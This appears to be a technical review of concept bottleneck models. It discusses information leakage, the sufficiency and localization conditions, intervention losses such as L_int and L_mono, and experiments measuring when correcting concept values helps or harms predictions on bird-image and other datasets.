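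Localization requires the part that an intervention changes to contain whatever the concept itself contributes to the label. If the residual contained a second copy of "black wings", the changeable part would add nothing to what the label predictor could get elsewhere, and the left side would be zero. A user could then correct "black wings" without changing the prediction, because the label predictor could still use the copy.

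The two-coin example, with only c1 annotated, shows how the conditions work. When a single score encodes both coins, an intervention replaces the whole score, so there is no residual. The left side of the sufficiency condition is then 0 and the right side is 0.5 bits, so the model fails the condition. When the concept value is exactly c1 and a residual holds c2, both sides are 0.5 bits and sufficiency holds.

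This second model does not meet the localization condition, even though its separation is as clean as possible. c1 carries 0.311 bits of information about the label when c2 is unknown, but an average of 0.5 bits when c2 is known, because c1 decides the label whenever c2 is 0. The two sides of the condition differ by 0.189 bits because only the left side takes the residual into account.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of the coins is 1, the encoder gets c1 wrong one time in ten, and the residual holds c2. The model predicts 90% of labels correctly, and correcting c1 raises this to 100%. But c1 alone carries no information about the label, so the right side of the condition is 0, while the left side is 0.53 bits.

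As the localization condition is written, benign leakage is not always necessary for a model to be both accurate and intervenable, contrary to Espinosa Zarlenga's claim. A model can be accurate and respond perfectly to corrections, yet fail the condition, if the missing information affects the information an annotated concept provides about the label. The condition requires only approximate equality but specifies no tolerance, and a difference of half a bit is large for a label with only one bit of entropy.

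The two conditions are not enough to make a model intervenable, and Espinosa Zarlenga never claimed they were. The result of a correction also depends on the label predictor, so no property of the representations could guarantee that corrections work. A hybrid CBM may well meet both conditions, since it keeps concept values and extra activations apart, but with ordinary joint training it responds poorly to corrections.

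### What minimizing L_int achieves

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a full-intervention loss to the training objective. This is the average label loss after every annotated concept has its true value:

L_int = E[L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)]

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after this correction. In independent training, a CBM's label predictor learns from true concepts alone. L_int extends this by also training the predictor on whatever the residual holds. RandInt, which randomly corrects concepts while a CEM trains, has a similar effect.

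The 2026 paper proves that minimizing L_int maximizes sufficiency. The proof uses cross-entropy as the label loss and has four steps:

1. For any given encoder, the average loss is H(Y|C,R) plus a penalty for the difference between the label predictor's probabilities and the correct ones.
2. If the label predictor is able to represent the correct probabilities, the best version of it has no penalty, which leaves H(Y|C,R).
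3. By the definition of mutual information, H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).
4. H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by increasing I(Y;R|C), the quantity in the sufficiency condition.

Because the encoder computes the residual from the input, I(Y;R|C) can't exceed I(Y;X|C), and the encoder gets as close to that limit as it can. In the two-coin example with the original label, L_int is at least 0.5 bits if the residual is empty but can fall to zero if the residual holds c2.

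One of the proof's two assumptions is that the label predictor is well specified, which the second step requires. A linear label predictor is often not well specified, for example when the label is 1 if exactly one coin is 1. The encoder then has to store the missing information in some other form, and the proof no longer guarantees that the residual will be the most informative one.

The other assumption is that interventions are already localized, so that after a full correction the label predictor receives exactly the true concepts and an untouched residual. Hybrid CBMs satisfy this by design. In a soft CBM, a full correction overwrites every value and leaves no residual, so L_int can't produce any sufficiency. In a CEM, a correction selects one of two vectors that both depend on the photograph, so the assumption holds only if the true concept value can be recovered from the selected vector.

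Even where both assumptions hold, the theorem does not imply that the model uses its concepts. A network could encode the species directly in the residual and ignore every concept value. Its residual would have maximal sufficiency and its L_int would be as low as possible, but correcting the concepts would not change the prediction. L_int does not penalize the residual for duplicating the concepts.

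Espinosa Zarlenga explains why trained models might avoid this outcome by appealing to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest of several solutions that fit the data equally well. Suppose training repeatedly sets "black wings" to its true value and then measures the label loss. The label predictor could learn to read "black wings" from the place where the intervention writes it, so the encoder would need to store only the remaining information elsewhere. Alternatively, the encoder could infer the wing color itself and store a second copy along with the remaining information. The encoder has less to do in the first solution, so training should favor it. If it does, the model will become both localized and intervenable, although L_int requires neither.

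The idea is plausible, but Espinosa Zarlenga presents it as a hypothesis and offers no measure of simplicity that would allow a proof. The comparison also omits a third solution, in which the encoder recognizes the species directly. Ordinary image classifiers learn to do this without concepts, so it may not be more complex than dividing the information between concepts and a residual. Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments with L_int fit the hypothesis, but good results after corrections don't establish that simplicity explains them.

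### A correct value that makes the prediction worse

In October 2026, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* showed that near-sufficiency and exact localization do not make corrections safe. Its five authors include Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji. Banerji also worked on the study by Parisini and colleagues that treats leakage as incompatible with interpretability.

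The paper defines intervention harm as the rise in average label loss when someone sets one or more concepts to their true values. Its proof constructs a model in which this harm is positive. Let C and U be independent fair coins. C is the annotated concept, and U is a relevant factor that nobody annotated. The label is a number,

Y = C + bU

where b is greater than 1, so the four combinations of C and U give four different labels. The encoder's concept value Ĉ is wrong with probability p. The residual is

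R = Ĉ XOR U

XOR is 0 if two values are equal and 1 if they differ. The residual therefore does not state U directly. It states whether U is the same as the predicted concept. The label predictor works out U by comparing the two, and outputs

f(Ĉ,R) = Ĉ + b(Ĉ XOR R)

Suppose that b = 2, C = 1, U = 0 and Ĉ = 0. The true label is 1. The residual is 0 because Ĉ and U are equal. The label predictor correctly infers that U = 0 and outputs 0, which gives a squared error of 1.

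Now a user corrects the concept from 0 to 1. The residual is still 0, which encodes that U equals the concept value. The label predictor therefore uses U = 1 and outputs 1 + 2 = 3, giving a squared error of 4. The user's correction to the concept is accurate, but it makes the model's value for U wrong.

The same thing happens in all four cases in which the encoder is wrong:

| C, U | True label | Ĉ | R | Prediction before correction | Prediction after correction |
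|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The squared error is 1 before each correction and 4 after it. When the encoder is right, the prediction is also right and a correction changes nothing. If p = 0.1, the average squared error rises from 0.1 to 0.4. In general, it rises from p to b²p.

Localization holds exactly in this example because both sides of the condition equal one bit. The true concept C carries one bit about the label because the label determines C. Given the residual, the predicted concept Ĉ also carries one bit about the label, because the label determines U, and U and the residual together determine Ĉ.

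Sufficiency holds only approximately. The concept lacks one bit of label information, U. Someone who knows the true C can infer U from the residual, but will be wrong whenever the encoder was wrong. With p = 0.1, the residual supplies only 0.53 of the missing bit, which is a poor approximation. With p = 0.01, it supplies 0.92. As p approaches zero, sufficiency becomes arbitrarily close to exact, yet a large enough b can still make the harm exceed any chosen limit.

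### How far the counterexample reaches

The harm in the theorem can be arbitrarily large only in absolute terms, because increasing b also spreads the labels further apart. As a share of the label's variance, the rise in squared error is less than 4p, so with p = 0.01 it stays below 4% no matter how large b is. As sufficiency improves, the harm becomes small relative to the label's variance.

Whether the correction does harm also depends on the loss. Measured by accuracy, it neither helps nor harms, because the model gets the same cases wrong before and after the correction. When p = 0.1, accuracy stays at 90%.

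Another limitation is that the label predictor was fitted only to uncorrected concept values, not to the combinations of concept and residual that arise after a correction. However, refitting it to corrected values would help very little. With p = 0.1 and b = 2, the best possible predictor for the corrected values still has an average squared error of 0.36. Ĉ and R together determine U exactly, but C and R do not, so the correction destroys information. The sufficiency condition is meant to prevent this kind of loss, and this example is far from meeting it.

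Even exact sufficiency would not make corrections safe, as a small change to the construction, which is not in the paper, shows. Let the residual hold two values, U and a flag that is 1 whenever the encoder's concept value is wrong. The residual now supplies the whole missing bit, so sufficiency and localization both hold exactly. A label predictor fitted to this model learns to reverse the concept value whenever the flag is 1, and all its predictions are correct. If a user then corrects a wrong concept, the flag is still 1, so the label predictor reverses the corrected value. The average squared error rises from 0 to p, and accuracy falls from 100% to 90% when p = 0.1.

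Real models could behave similarly without an explicit flag. Suppose an encoder misjudges a raven's size as medium, but other activations contain enough evidence of a raven for the label predictor to compensate. When a user corrects the size, the label predictor may still compensate for the original error. The label loss encourages this compensation because it improves accuracy as long as nobody intervenes.

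In this version, a label predictor fitted to corrected values would make no mistakes, but the same predictor has to handle uncorrected values too. When the concept value is 0 and the flag is 1, the true concept is 1 without an intervention and 0 with one. The label predictor receives the same numbers in both cases, so it can't be right in both. A large weight on L_int favors the corrected case, so the model relies on the concept value and ignores the flag, which lowers its accuracy without corrections from 100% to 90%.

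L_int would also discourage the original XOR code, because a residual that encodes U directly allows perfect predictions after a correction. More generally, if sufficiency holds exactly and the label predictor minimizes L_int, correcting every concept can't raise the average cross-entropy. The corrected model then has the true concepts as well as all the label information in the photograph, so no model that uses only the photograph can have a lower average loss.

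The counterexample is therefore a stronger objection to the two conditions than to L_int. It proves that good representations do not guarantee a label predictor that responds well to corrections, which Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded.

The guarantee for L_int covers only cases where someone corrects every concept. With 22 concepts, there are about 4.2 million combinations of corrected and uncorrected concepts, and L_int trains the label predictor on only one of them. A doctor who checks two or three findings will create a different combination, and *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* also reports harm from such partial corrections in experiments.

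## Intervention tests on leaky models

Researchers correct concepts in trained models and measure how the label predictions change. These tests show how often correct interventions make predictions worse in models trained on real data, whereas a proof can show only that this is possible.

### How to make and read an intervention curve

To make an intervention curve, researchers run a trained model on test images whose true concepts they know and record its label accuracy. Then they set one concept, or one group of concepts, to its true value in every image, recompute the labels and record the accuracy again. They repeat this until they have corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga corrected whole groups on CUB, so a curve for the incomplete version of CUB, with 22 concepts in 7 groups, has at most eight points.

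The order of corrections affects the middle of the curve but not its ends. Parisini and colleagues randomly picked the next concept to correct for each image. Other researchers use a policy that selects the concept whose correction should help most, which takes much more computation when a model has many concepts.

The left end of the curve shows the model's ordinary accuracy, and the right end shows its accuracy when the label predictor receives the true concepts plus any information the corrections left in place. A rising curve normally means that the label predictor responds to concepts as an expert would expect, while a falling curve suggests that it relied on something the true concept values don't contain. Parisini and colleagues tested this on a task like the two-coin example, but with both coins annotated. A hard CBM improved with each correction, while soft CBMs responded worse to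 corrections the more they leaked.

Most corrections in such a test change values that were already right. The joint CBM of Koh and colleagues got 3.1% of its 112 concept values wrong, which is three or four per photograph. The other 108 or so were on the right side of 0.5, so correcting them only replaces a value such as 0.9 with 1. The curve therefore combines the benefit of fixing a few wrong values with the effect of overwriting many right ones, which may also contain leaked information.

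### Which leaky models respond to corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga compared several leaky models with the independent CBM on CUB, using 22 concepts and then all 112. Some of the leaky models responded to corrections about as well as or better than the independent CBM. Others gained nothing from corrections when concepts were missing.

| Model | Leaked information after a correction | 22 concepts | 112 concepts |
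|---|---|---|---|
| CEM trained with random interventions | stays | improves | improves |
| ProbCBM | stays | improves | improves |
| Hybrid CBM, few extra activations | stays | improves | improves |
| Hybrid CBM, 500 extra activations | stays | does not improve | improves, but less than the independent CBM |
| CEM trained without random interventions | stays | does not improve | improves slightly |
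| Joint logit CBM | overwritten | does not improve | improves, but less than the independent CBM |

Leakage sometimes makes a model unresponsive to corrections, at least when the concept set is incomplete (last three rows), but it does not always do so (first three rows).

The results with all 112 concepts are harder to interpret because, on this version of CUB, the true concepts identify the species on their own. Every leaky model improved, but even a label predictor that gives the named concepts modest weight receives strong evidence once all of them are corrected. A good intervention curve on a complete concept set is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga asks researchers to report intervention results on incomplete sets and to vary how incomplete they are.

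### Corrections that overwrite leaked information

In a soft or logit CBM, a correction overwrites any leaked information in the concept's value. Once someone has corrected every concept, the label predictor can do no better than the best predictor trained on true concepts.

After a correction, hybrid CBMs still carry information from the photograph in their extra activations, and CEMs carry it in the selected vector. In ProbCBMs, a correction also replaces one vector with another that depends on the photograph. Even when every concept is corrected, these models can be more accurate than the true concepts alone would allow.

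The table shows that preserving leaked information isn't enough for interventions to help. The large hybrid CBM and the CEM without random interventions both preserve it, and neither improved with 22 concepts. In the large hybrid CBM, the 500 extra activations can probably encode a full description of the species, so the label predictor doesn't need the named concepts. A smaller residual holds less information, so the label predictor benefits from using the named concepts as well.

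Espinosa Zarlenga attributes the success of CEMs and ProbCBMs to RandInt, which corrected each concept during training with probability 0.25 in CEMs and 0.5 in ProbCBMs. The 2026 paper describes this as implicitly minimizing the full-intervention loss, L_int.

However, the two procedures train the label predictor on different cases. If each of 22 concepts independently has a one in four chance of replacement, RandInt corrects 5.5 of them on average. It would correct all 22 about once in 18 trillion attempts, whereas L_int corrects all 22 every time. Users are likely to correct only a few concepts, so RandInt is closer to what they do.

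### Adding the full-intervention loss

Espinosa Zarlenga added L_int, the label loss after a full correction, to six designs that had responded badly to corrections on the 22-concept task: joint soft CBMs, joint logit CBMs, post-hoc CBMs with and without a residual, hybrid CBMs with 500 extra activations, and CEMs without RandInt. All six responded better, often without losing label or concept accuracy. L_int requires one more pass through the label predictor, which lengthened CEM training by about 10%.

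The large hybrid CBM gives the best evidence that corrections can still be useful in a leaky model. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected, so it must have used information that the true concepts lack. Its concept predictions were about as good as the independent CBM's, with a mean AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%. Espinosa Zarlenga reports that RandInt had not produced the same result in hybrid CBMs in earlier experiments.

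Espinosa Zarlenga also cites this hybrid CBM's significantly larger area under the intervention curve as evidence of higher intervenability. That measure is less convincing, because a model with high accuracy can have a large area even if corrections don't improve its accuracy. Suppose a hybrid CBM starts at 73.3% and stays there after every correction, while the independent CBM rises in a straight line from 47.6% to 83.6%, the accuracy that Parisini and colleagues obtained from the true values of the 22 concepts. The independent CBM would average 65.6% along the curve, so the hybrid CBM would have the larger area even though corrections had no effect on its accuracy.

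Espinosa Zarlenga used the same measure to choose the weight of L_int, trying 0, 1, 5 and 10 for each model and keeping the value that gave the largest area on validation data. This was 5 for hybrid CBMs and CEMs, and 10 for most others. All other settings were the same as in an earlier study. A different weight might have produced a steeper curve or a higher starting point.

For logit CBMs, some of the improvement may be unrelated to leakage. With L_int, a correction sets a concept's score to +5 if the concept is present and −5 if it is absent, so the label predictor is trained on these values thousands of times. Without L_int, its training data may never include 22 scores of exactly +5 or −5 together, and it may predict poorly simply because the input differs from that data.

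In slides for the 2026 conference, Espinosa Zarlenga says that leaky models trained with L_int are as intervenable as non-leaky ones while remaining more accurate. The slides show four designs. For the joint logit CBM, the claim can hold only for part of the curve, because the full correction at the right end overwrites all of the model's scores and leaves it with no information that the independent CBM lacks. The residual post-hoc CBM, the large hybrid CBM and the CEM all keep information from the photograph.

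### A network without a concept loss

In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with the label loss and L_int but no concept loss, so nothing directly rewarded the network for predicting concepts. L_int was the label loss after setting 22 chosen neurons in the second-to-last layer to the true values of the 22 concepts. The other neurons in that layer could carry any information.

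Setting the 22 neurons to their true concept values made the trained network more accurate. Without interventions, the neurons also predicted their concepts, with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.79%, where 50% is chance.

This may be because the same label predictor handles both corrected and uncorrected inputs. Suppose L_int trains the predictor to treat a 1 in the seventh neuron as evidence for black wings. The encoder can then reduce the ordinary label loss by outputting a high value there for birds with black wings.

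The experiment only partly supports Espinosa Zarlenga's hypothesis that L_int encourages localization as well as sufficiency. An AUC shows that a neuron contains information about its concept, but localization also requires that the rest of the layer not hold a second copy of that information. The network had no concept loss, but it still used concept annotations because L_int needs them.

The result also weakens intervenability as a sign of good explanations. The 22 neurons predicted their concepts much less well than the hybrid CBM's concept values did, with an AUC of 80.79% against 93.65%. A user who read them as an explanation would be misinformed more often, yet the network still responded well to corrections. A rising curve shows how a model uses values that people supply, not whether the model's own values are right.

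### Four more datasets

Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the tests on four other sets of concepts.

| Dataset | Concepts | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AwA2, photographs of animals | 9 of 85, chosen at random | most of the relevant concepts are missing |
| CIFAR10, small photographs of objects | 143, annotated by foundation models | the annotations are incomplete and often wrong |
| SUN, photographs of 717 kinds of scene | 102 | about 20 images per class, and vague concepts such as "moist" |
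| CUB, all attributes | 312 | the set is complete, but some annotations are unreliable |

On all four, adding L_int made models that preserve leaked information, such as hybrid CBMs and CEMs, respond well to corrections.

On AwA2, joint soft CBMs trained with L_int were more accurate than independent CBMs before any correction, but their accuracy fell as more concepts were corrected. As in the two-coin example, corrections can overwrite leaked information that the true concepts cannot replace, and training with L_int does not give a soft CBM another place to store it.

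A soft CBM whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% during intervention may end exactly where the independent CBM ends, so a falling curve of this kind doesn't mean that leakage made the corrected model worse than a non-leaky one. But a user sees correct information making the predictions worse and has no reason to supply it.

SUN has so few images per class that a residual can memorize the training images and their labels. The label predictor then does well on the training data without using the concepts, so L_int is low and does not push the model to use them. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga also randomly switched off 75% of the residual neurons during training, and compared models with and without this step. The need for it suggests that L_int alone may be too weak when the residual can solve the training task without the concepts.

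### Alignment leakage

Parisini and colleagues question whether a good intervention curve from a CEM shows that the model uses the concept. They call whichever of a concept's two vectors matches the photograph "aligned". For a large bird, this is the vector for "large is present", and for a small bird, it is the vector for "large is absent". A correct intervention always selects the aligned vector.

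RandInt supplies correct values during training, so it also selects aligned vectors. The model can therefore perform better under interventions by putting more information about the species into aligned vectors than unaligned ones. With this alignment leakage, a correction can help even if the concept itself contributes little.

A constructed example shows how large the effect could be. The concept is a fair coin flip, independent of the label, and each vector is a single number. The aligned number is 1 if the label is 1 and −1 if the label is 0. The unaligned number is 2 or −2 at random. The encoder always assigns a probability of 0.6 to the concept's correct value, so the label predictor receives 0.6 times the aligned number plus 0.4 times the unaligned one. It outputs 1 whenever this sum exceeds 0.3.

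| True label | Aligned | Unaligned | Total before correction | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.2 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −2 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |

After a correction, the label predictor receives only the aligned number, and accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. The intervention curve looks ideal, even though the concept is irrelevant to the label and the encoder had already predicted the concept correctly.

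To measure the effect in real CEMs, Parisini and colleagues estimated how much information each kind of vector carries about the label. They compared the "present" vector with the "absent" one for images in which a concept is present, and did the reverse for images in which it is absent. Their score, the sum of the two differences, is zero when aligned and unaligned vectors are equally informative and positive when the aligned ones carry more information.

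The score was clearly above zero on two of the five datasets, CUB and the tabular data. It did not differ from zero on dSprites, 3dshapes or the skin lesion images. It was higher in models with strong concept supervision and frequent random interventions, which fits the proposed explanation.

There may be a simpler cause. If the encoder is almost certain that a bird is large, the "absent" vector has a weight close to zero and hardly affects the label loss, so it gets little training on large birds. Strong supervision and frequent interventions both push the weights closer to 0 and 1, which would leave unaligned vectors with even less training. Aligned vectors could then become more informative even if exploiting interventions gave no advantage, but a good intervention curve would be just as ambiguous.

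Parisini and colleagues suggest that such mechanisms may help explain why CEMs trained with RandInt respond well to corrections and those trained without it respond only mildly. They do not estimate how much of the improvement comes from alignment leakage. One way to find out would be to set each concept to the model's own yes/no answer, which selects a vector without giving the model new information. In the constructed example, this would raise accuracy as much as a true correction. When Skirzyński and colleagues did this with a CEM on their robot drawings, accuracy fell by 18 points, so selecting a single vector was not enough to improve accuracy there.

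Alignment leakage cannot explain the results for hybrid CBMs. Correcting a concept in a hybrid CBM sets its value to 0 or 1 and does not select anything computed from the photograph. If accuracy then rises, the label predictor must be using the concept value. The hybrid CBM trained with L_int is therefore better evidence for Espinosa Zarlenga's position than the CEMs.

Both sides accept that a leaky model can have a good intervention curve, but they disagree about whether such a model is interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga treats intervenability as one of the criteria for interpretability, while Parisini and colleagues use a definition of interpretability that excludes leaky models.

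### Correcting only some of the concepts

An intervention curve averages over many images, and usually over many orders in which the concepts are corrected. It can therefore rise steadily even if some orders make predictions worse along the way. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* examines individual orders for this reason. It defines harm as a rise in average label loss, and distinguishes between harm caused by correcting every concept and harm caused by correcting only some.

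Even with L_int, which trains only the fully corrected case, partial corrections can make predictions worse. Suppose a label predictor depends on the difference between two concept values, "large" and "thick beak", and both are true of a raven. The encoder gives each a value of 0.6, so the difference is 0, the same as for the true values, and the prediction is correct. If a user corrects only "large", the difference becomes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the model may predict another species. Correcting "thick beak" as well brings the difference back to 0 and restores the correct prediction.

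This example involves no leakage and would hold even with a complete concept set. The paper also acknowledges that correcting one concept without the concepts related to it can create combinations that were absent from the label predictor's training. In a hybrid CBM, the residual adds another problem, because the label predictor may have learned to combine it with the encoder's errors.

The researchers first used artificial data with five annotated concepts and 2 to 15 relevant but unannotated factors. The label depended on a weighted sum of the concepts and factors, plus noise. They trained 10,500 hybrid CBMs, varying the weight of the unannotated factors, the correlations, the training losses and the random starting point. With only five concepts, they could test all 32 combinations of corrected and uncorrected concepts and all 120 orders of correction.

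Without any intervention loss, 84% of correction orders included a harmful state. With L_int, full corrections helped on average, but partial corrections could still do harm. When the unannotated factors had more weight, full corrections did more harm and harmful orders were more common, but the worst harm from partial corrections did not clearly depend on that weight.

These associations need careful interpretation because raising the weight of the unannotated factors also lowered the weight of the annotated concepts, which left less benefit to gain from correcting them. Harm is measured net of benefits, so it can rise when the benefits shrink, even if corrections do no more damage.

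### Fifty bird attributes at a time

The second experiment used photographs from CUB. The researchers drew 80 sets of 50 attributes from the 312 available and trained three hybrid CBMs on each set: one without an intervention loss, one with L_int, and one with L_int and a new loss. Each model received image features from a fixed version of CLIP and had 32 residual activations. The researchers tested the three models for each set with the same 512 random correction orders.

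They chose the sets to vary in how much each reveals about the species. To measure this, they trained a linear classifier on the true values of each set's 50 attributes. Depending on the set, its loss was 60% to 86% of the loss of a classifier that used only species frequencies. By this measure, even the most complete set left most of the uncertainty about the species unresolved.

In models trained without an intervention loss (L_int), correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198. In models trained with L_int, the same correction lowered the loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders tested still passed through at least one harmful state. The harm from full corrections, the worst harm from partial corrections, and the share of harmful orders were all greater when the concept set was more incomplete.

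Both experiments used only hybrid CBMs, so there is no leak-free model for comparison. The results show that partial harm can occur in leaky models trained with L_int, but not that leakage causes it. The example with the two concept values suggests that an independent CBM might also get worse after some partial corrections.

### A loss for partial corrections

The new loss, L_mono, penalizes any single correction that makes the prediction worse. Let S be the set of concepts already corrected, i the next concept to correct, and ℓ_S the label loss for one image after the corrections in S. Then

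L_mono = E[max(0, ℓ_{S∪{i}} − ℓ_S)]

If correcting the beak shape raises a photograph's loss from 1.2 to 1.3, the penalty is 0.1. If the correction instead lowers the loss to 1.1, the penalty is zero. The formula applies to each photograph before averaging, so a lower loss on one cannot offset a higher loss on another.

If correcting one more concept never raised the loss, correcting some or all of the concepts could not raise it either, in any order. Checking every case is impossible with 50 concepts, because there are about 28 quadrillion combinations of a set S of already corrected concepts and a next concept i to correct. The researchers therefore sampled five combinations for each batch of training images. They first chose the size of S at random, so that early and late corrections were equally likely to be sampled.

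They also prevented L_mono from changing the concept predictions directly. Otherwise the encoder could reduce the penalty by altering its concept predictions to suit the label predictor, making them less accurate. On the artificial data, this avoided a significant increase in concept error. L_mono can still adjust the residual and the label predictor.

The table compares the two kinds of model trained with an intervention loss on CUB. Concept error is the mean squared difference between predicted and true concept values.

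| | L_int only | L_int and L_mono |
|---|---|---|
| Worst partial harm, averaged over the 80 concept sets | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Orders with at least one harmful state | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Species accuracy without corrections | 78.21% | 78.11% |
| Concept error | 0.1558 | 0.1461 |

L_mono removed most of the measured partial harm and lowered species accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The models without an intervention loss had nearly the same accuracy (77.94%) but a lower concept error (0.1410) than the models trained with L_int, with or without L_mono. In this experiment, L_int made the concept predictions slightly worse, and adding L_mono reversed part of that decline.

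L_mono only stops the label loss from rising, while L_int rewards a low label loss after a full correction. On the artificial data, L_mono alone reduced the harm from full corrections less than L_int did, but adding L_mono to L_int cut the worst harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%.

A model can satisfy L_mono by ignoring its concepts. If corrections never change the prediction, they never make it worse, and the penalty is always zero. In the CUB experiment, L_mono had a weight of 100 and L_int a weight of 1, so the incentive to avoid harm from corrections was much stronger than the incentive to benefit from them. A test of L_mono should therefore report how much corrections help as well as how often they hurt.

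### How much the harm matters

All the average harms on CUB are small. If a model gives the correct species a probability of 50%, a rise of 0.0198 in the loss lowers that probability to 49.0%, a rise of 0.0054 lowers it to 49.7%, and a rise of 0.0004 lowers it to 49.98%.

The percentages of harmful orders make the problem look more serious than it is. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* counts a state as harmful if the average loss on the test images rises by more than 0.00000001. Each order passes through 49 intermediate states, and a single harmful state makes the whole order count as harmful. The fall from 91.2% to 51.4% shows that L_mono has an effect, but neither figure measures how often a correction would change a decision.

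However, averages can hide serious cases. A correction that makes predictions much worse for a few birds and slightly better for all the others would count as safe. The 512 orders also cover at most about 25,000 of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible combinations, so worse ones may exist.

The benefits of correction were just as small. After training with L_int, correcting all 50 concepts would raise a 50% probability for the right species to only 50.1%. By contrast, correcting 22 concepts substantially improved Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid CBMs on photographs from the same dataset.

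One likely reason is that the experiments use different annotations. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, the true value of a concept is the majority vote for the whole species, so each correction gives the model information about the species that the photograph may not show. In the experiment with 50 attributes, the true value is what an annotator recorded for that photograph. Saralajew and Pastor found that these two values often disagree, so some of the supposedly correct values are probably wrong, and some of the measured harm may come from annotation errors. The experiments also differ in the weight of L_int and the image features. Still, steep intervention curves on the standard version of CUB may greatly overstate what corrections can achieve with annotations of individual images.

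The researchers acknowledge that the order of corrections is a further limitation. They corrected attributes one at a time in random order, so a bird could temporarily have two wing colors, the corrected one and a wrong one that the model still predicted. A person looking at the wing would correct both at once. Someone reviewing a medical image would probably start with the findings that look wrong or matter most for the diagnosis. Such corrections may do less harm than random ones because they create more plausible combinations. But they may do more harm because they concentrate on the concepts that the encoder gets wrong, where the label predictor is most likely to have learned to compensate for the errors.

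## Tests of whether the explanation describes the model's reasoning

A user who reads a model's concept list wants to know whether those concepts led to the prediction. An intervention curve cannot show this, because it measures how the prediction changes when people supply the concept values. A model can respond well to corrections and still base much of its original prediction on information it doesn't display.

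### Competing standards of interpretability

Parisini and colleagues require traceability, which means that the output follows uniquely and deterministically from the activation of meaningful concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga instead uses proxies that researchers commonly report: label accuracy, concept accuracy, intervenability and the weights that a linear label predictor gives to each concept. Without a stated criterion of interpretability, a claim such as "leakage makes models uninterpretable" cannot be disproved, and Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that most such claims are unfalsifiable.

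The charge is fair against a paper that calls leaky models uninterpretable without saying what would count as interpretable, but not against Parisini and colleagues, whose standard anyone can test. If a model displays the same yes/no concepts for two photographs but predicts different species, something other than those yes/no values caused the difference. In the two-coin example with only c1 annotated, the scores 0.05 and 0.35 both mean "c1 is false", but the model outputs 0 for one and 1 for the other.

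Whether a soft CBM passes the test depends on what counts as an activation. Its label predictor receives only concept probabilities, so the exact probabilities always determine its output, even if they leak information. The model fails only if users are meant to read each probability as "present" or "absent", as in the example Parisini and colleagues give for yes/no concepts.

A label predictor may also ignore leaked information, so a leakage score above zero doesn't prove that the explanation misdescribes the model's reasoning. Parisini and colleagues accept that leakage in a soft CBM may be tolerable under strong concept supervision, because the model may rely on it less than on the concepts themselves. Traceability is then a matter of degree, which depends on how much of a prediction the displayed concepts account for.

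Debot and Marra (2025) propose a criterion for this in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. They call a prediction representation interpretable if it uses only quantities people can interpret, which in these models are the supervised concepts. They call a model functionally interpretable if people can follow the calculation that leads to the label, such as a weighted sum or a short logical rule. A linear label predictor that puts all its weight on one unnamed activation meets only the second definition, because it is easy to follow but ignores the concepts. A neural network that receives only yes/no concepts meets only the first, because people can't follow its calculation.

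A model can do well on Espinosa Zarlenga's proxies without being representation interpretable. Debot and Marra point out that a model may rely on its concepts, and so respond strongly to corrections, while also getting a lot of information about the label from its side channel.

### A leaky and a non-leaky model compared

To test the proxies, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the hybrid CBM with 500 extra activations and L_int to the independent CBM, both trained on CUB with 22 concepts. The hybrid model matches the independent one on concepts, does better under interventions and correctly identifies 73.3% of birds, against 47.6% for the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks by what definition the hybrid model is less interpretable.

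One possible answer is that the hybrid model uses its concepts differently. Both label predictors are linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare the weights they use to score each species. For each species, the test counted how many values were among the five with the largest weights in both models. The last row below shows the number expected by chance.

| Compared with an independent CBM | Average matches out of 5 |
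|---|---|
| Another independent CBM with a different random starting point | 4.45 ± 0.75 |
| Hybrid CBM with L_int | 4.31 ± 0.86 |
| Hybrid CBM without L_int | 2.01 ± 0.21 |
| Five values picked at random from the hybrid's 522 | 0.05 |

The independent CBM has only named concepts, so every match is a named concept. On average, at least 4.31 of the hybrid model's five largest weights therefore belong to named concepts, although these make up only 4% of the values its label predictor receives. With longer or shorter lists, the hybrid model still matched the independent CBM about as well as a second independent CBM did, until the lists became so long that random lists matched equally well.

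Some similarity is expected because both label predictors learn from the true values of all 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga describes independent training as what training with L_int approaches as the weight on L_int grows. The overlap is good evidence that L_int gives the most important concepts a similar role in both models.

### What the largest weights leave out

Although their weights are similar, the two models predict different species for at least 25.7% of the photographs, because their accuracies differ by 25.7 percentage points. Their concept predictions are about equally good, so most of the difference in accuracy probably comes from the 500 extra activations.

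Small weights can have a large effect if there are enough of them. Suppose five named concepts are present in a photograph and each adds 2 points to the score for "raven" relative to "crow", giving "raven" a lead of 10. Each of the 500 extra activations has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1 or −1. If 310 of them favor "crow" and 190 favor "raven", they give "crow" a net 12 points, so the model predicts "crow". The extra activations determine the prediction even though the five largest weights all belong to named concepts.

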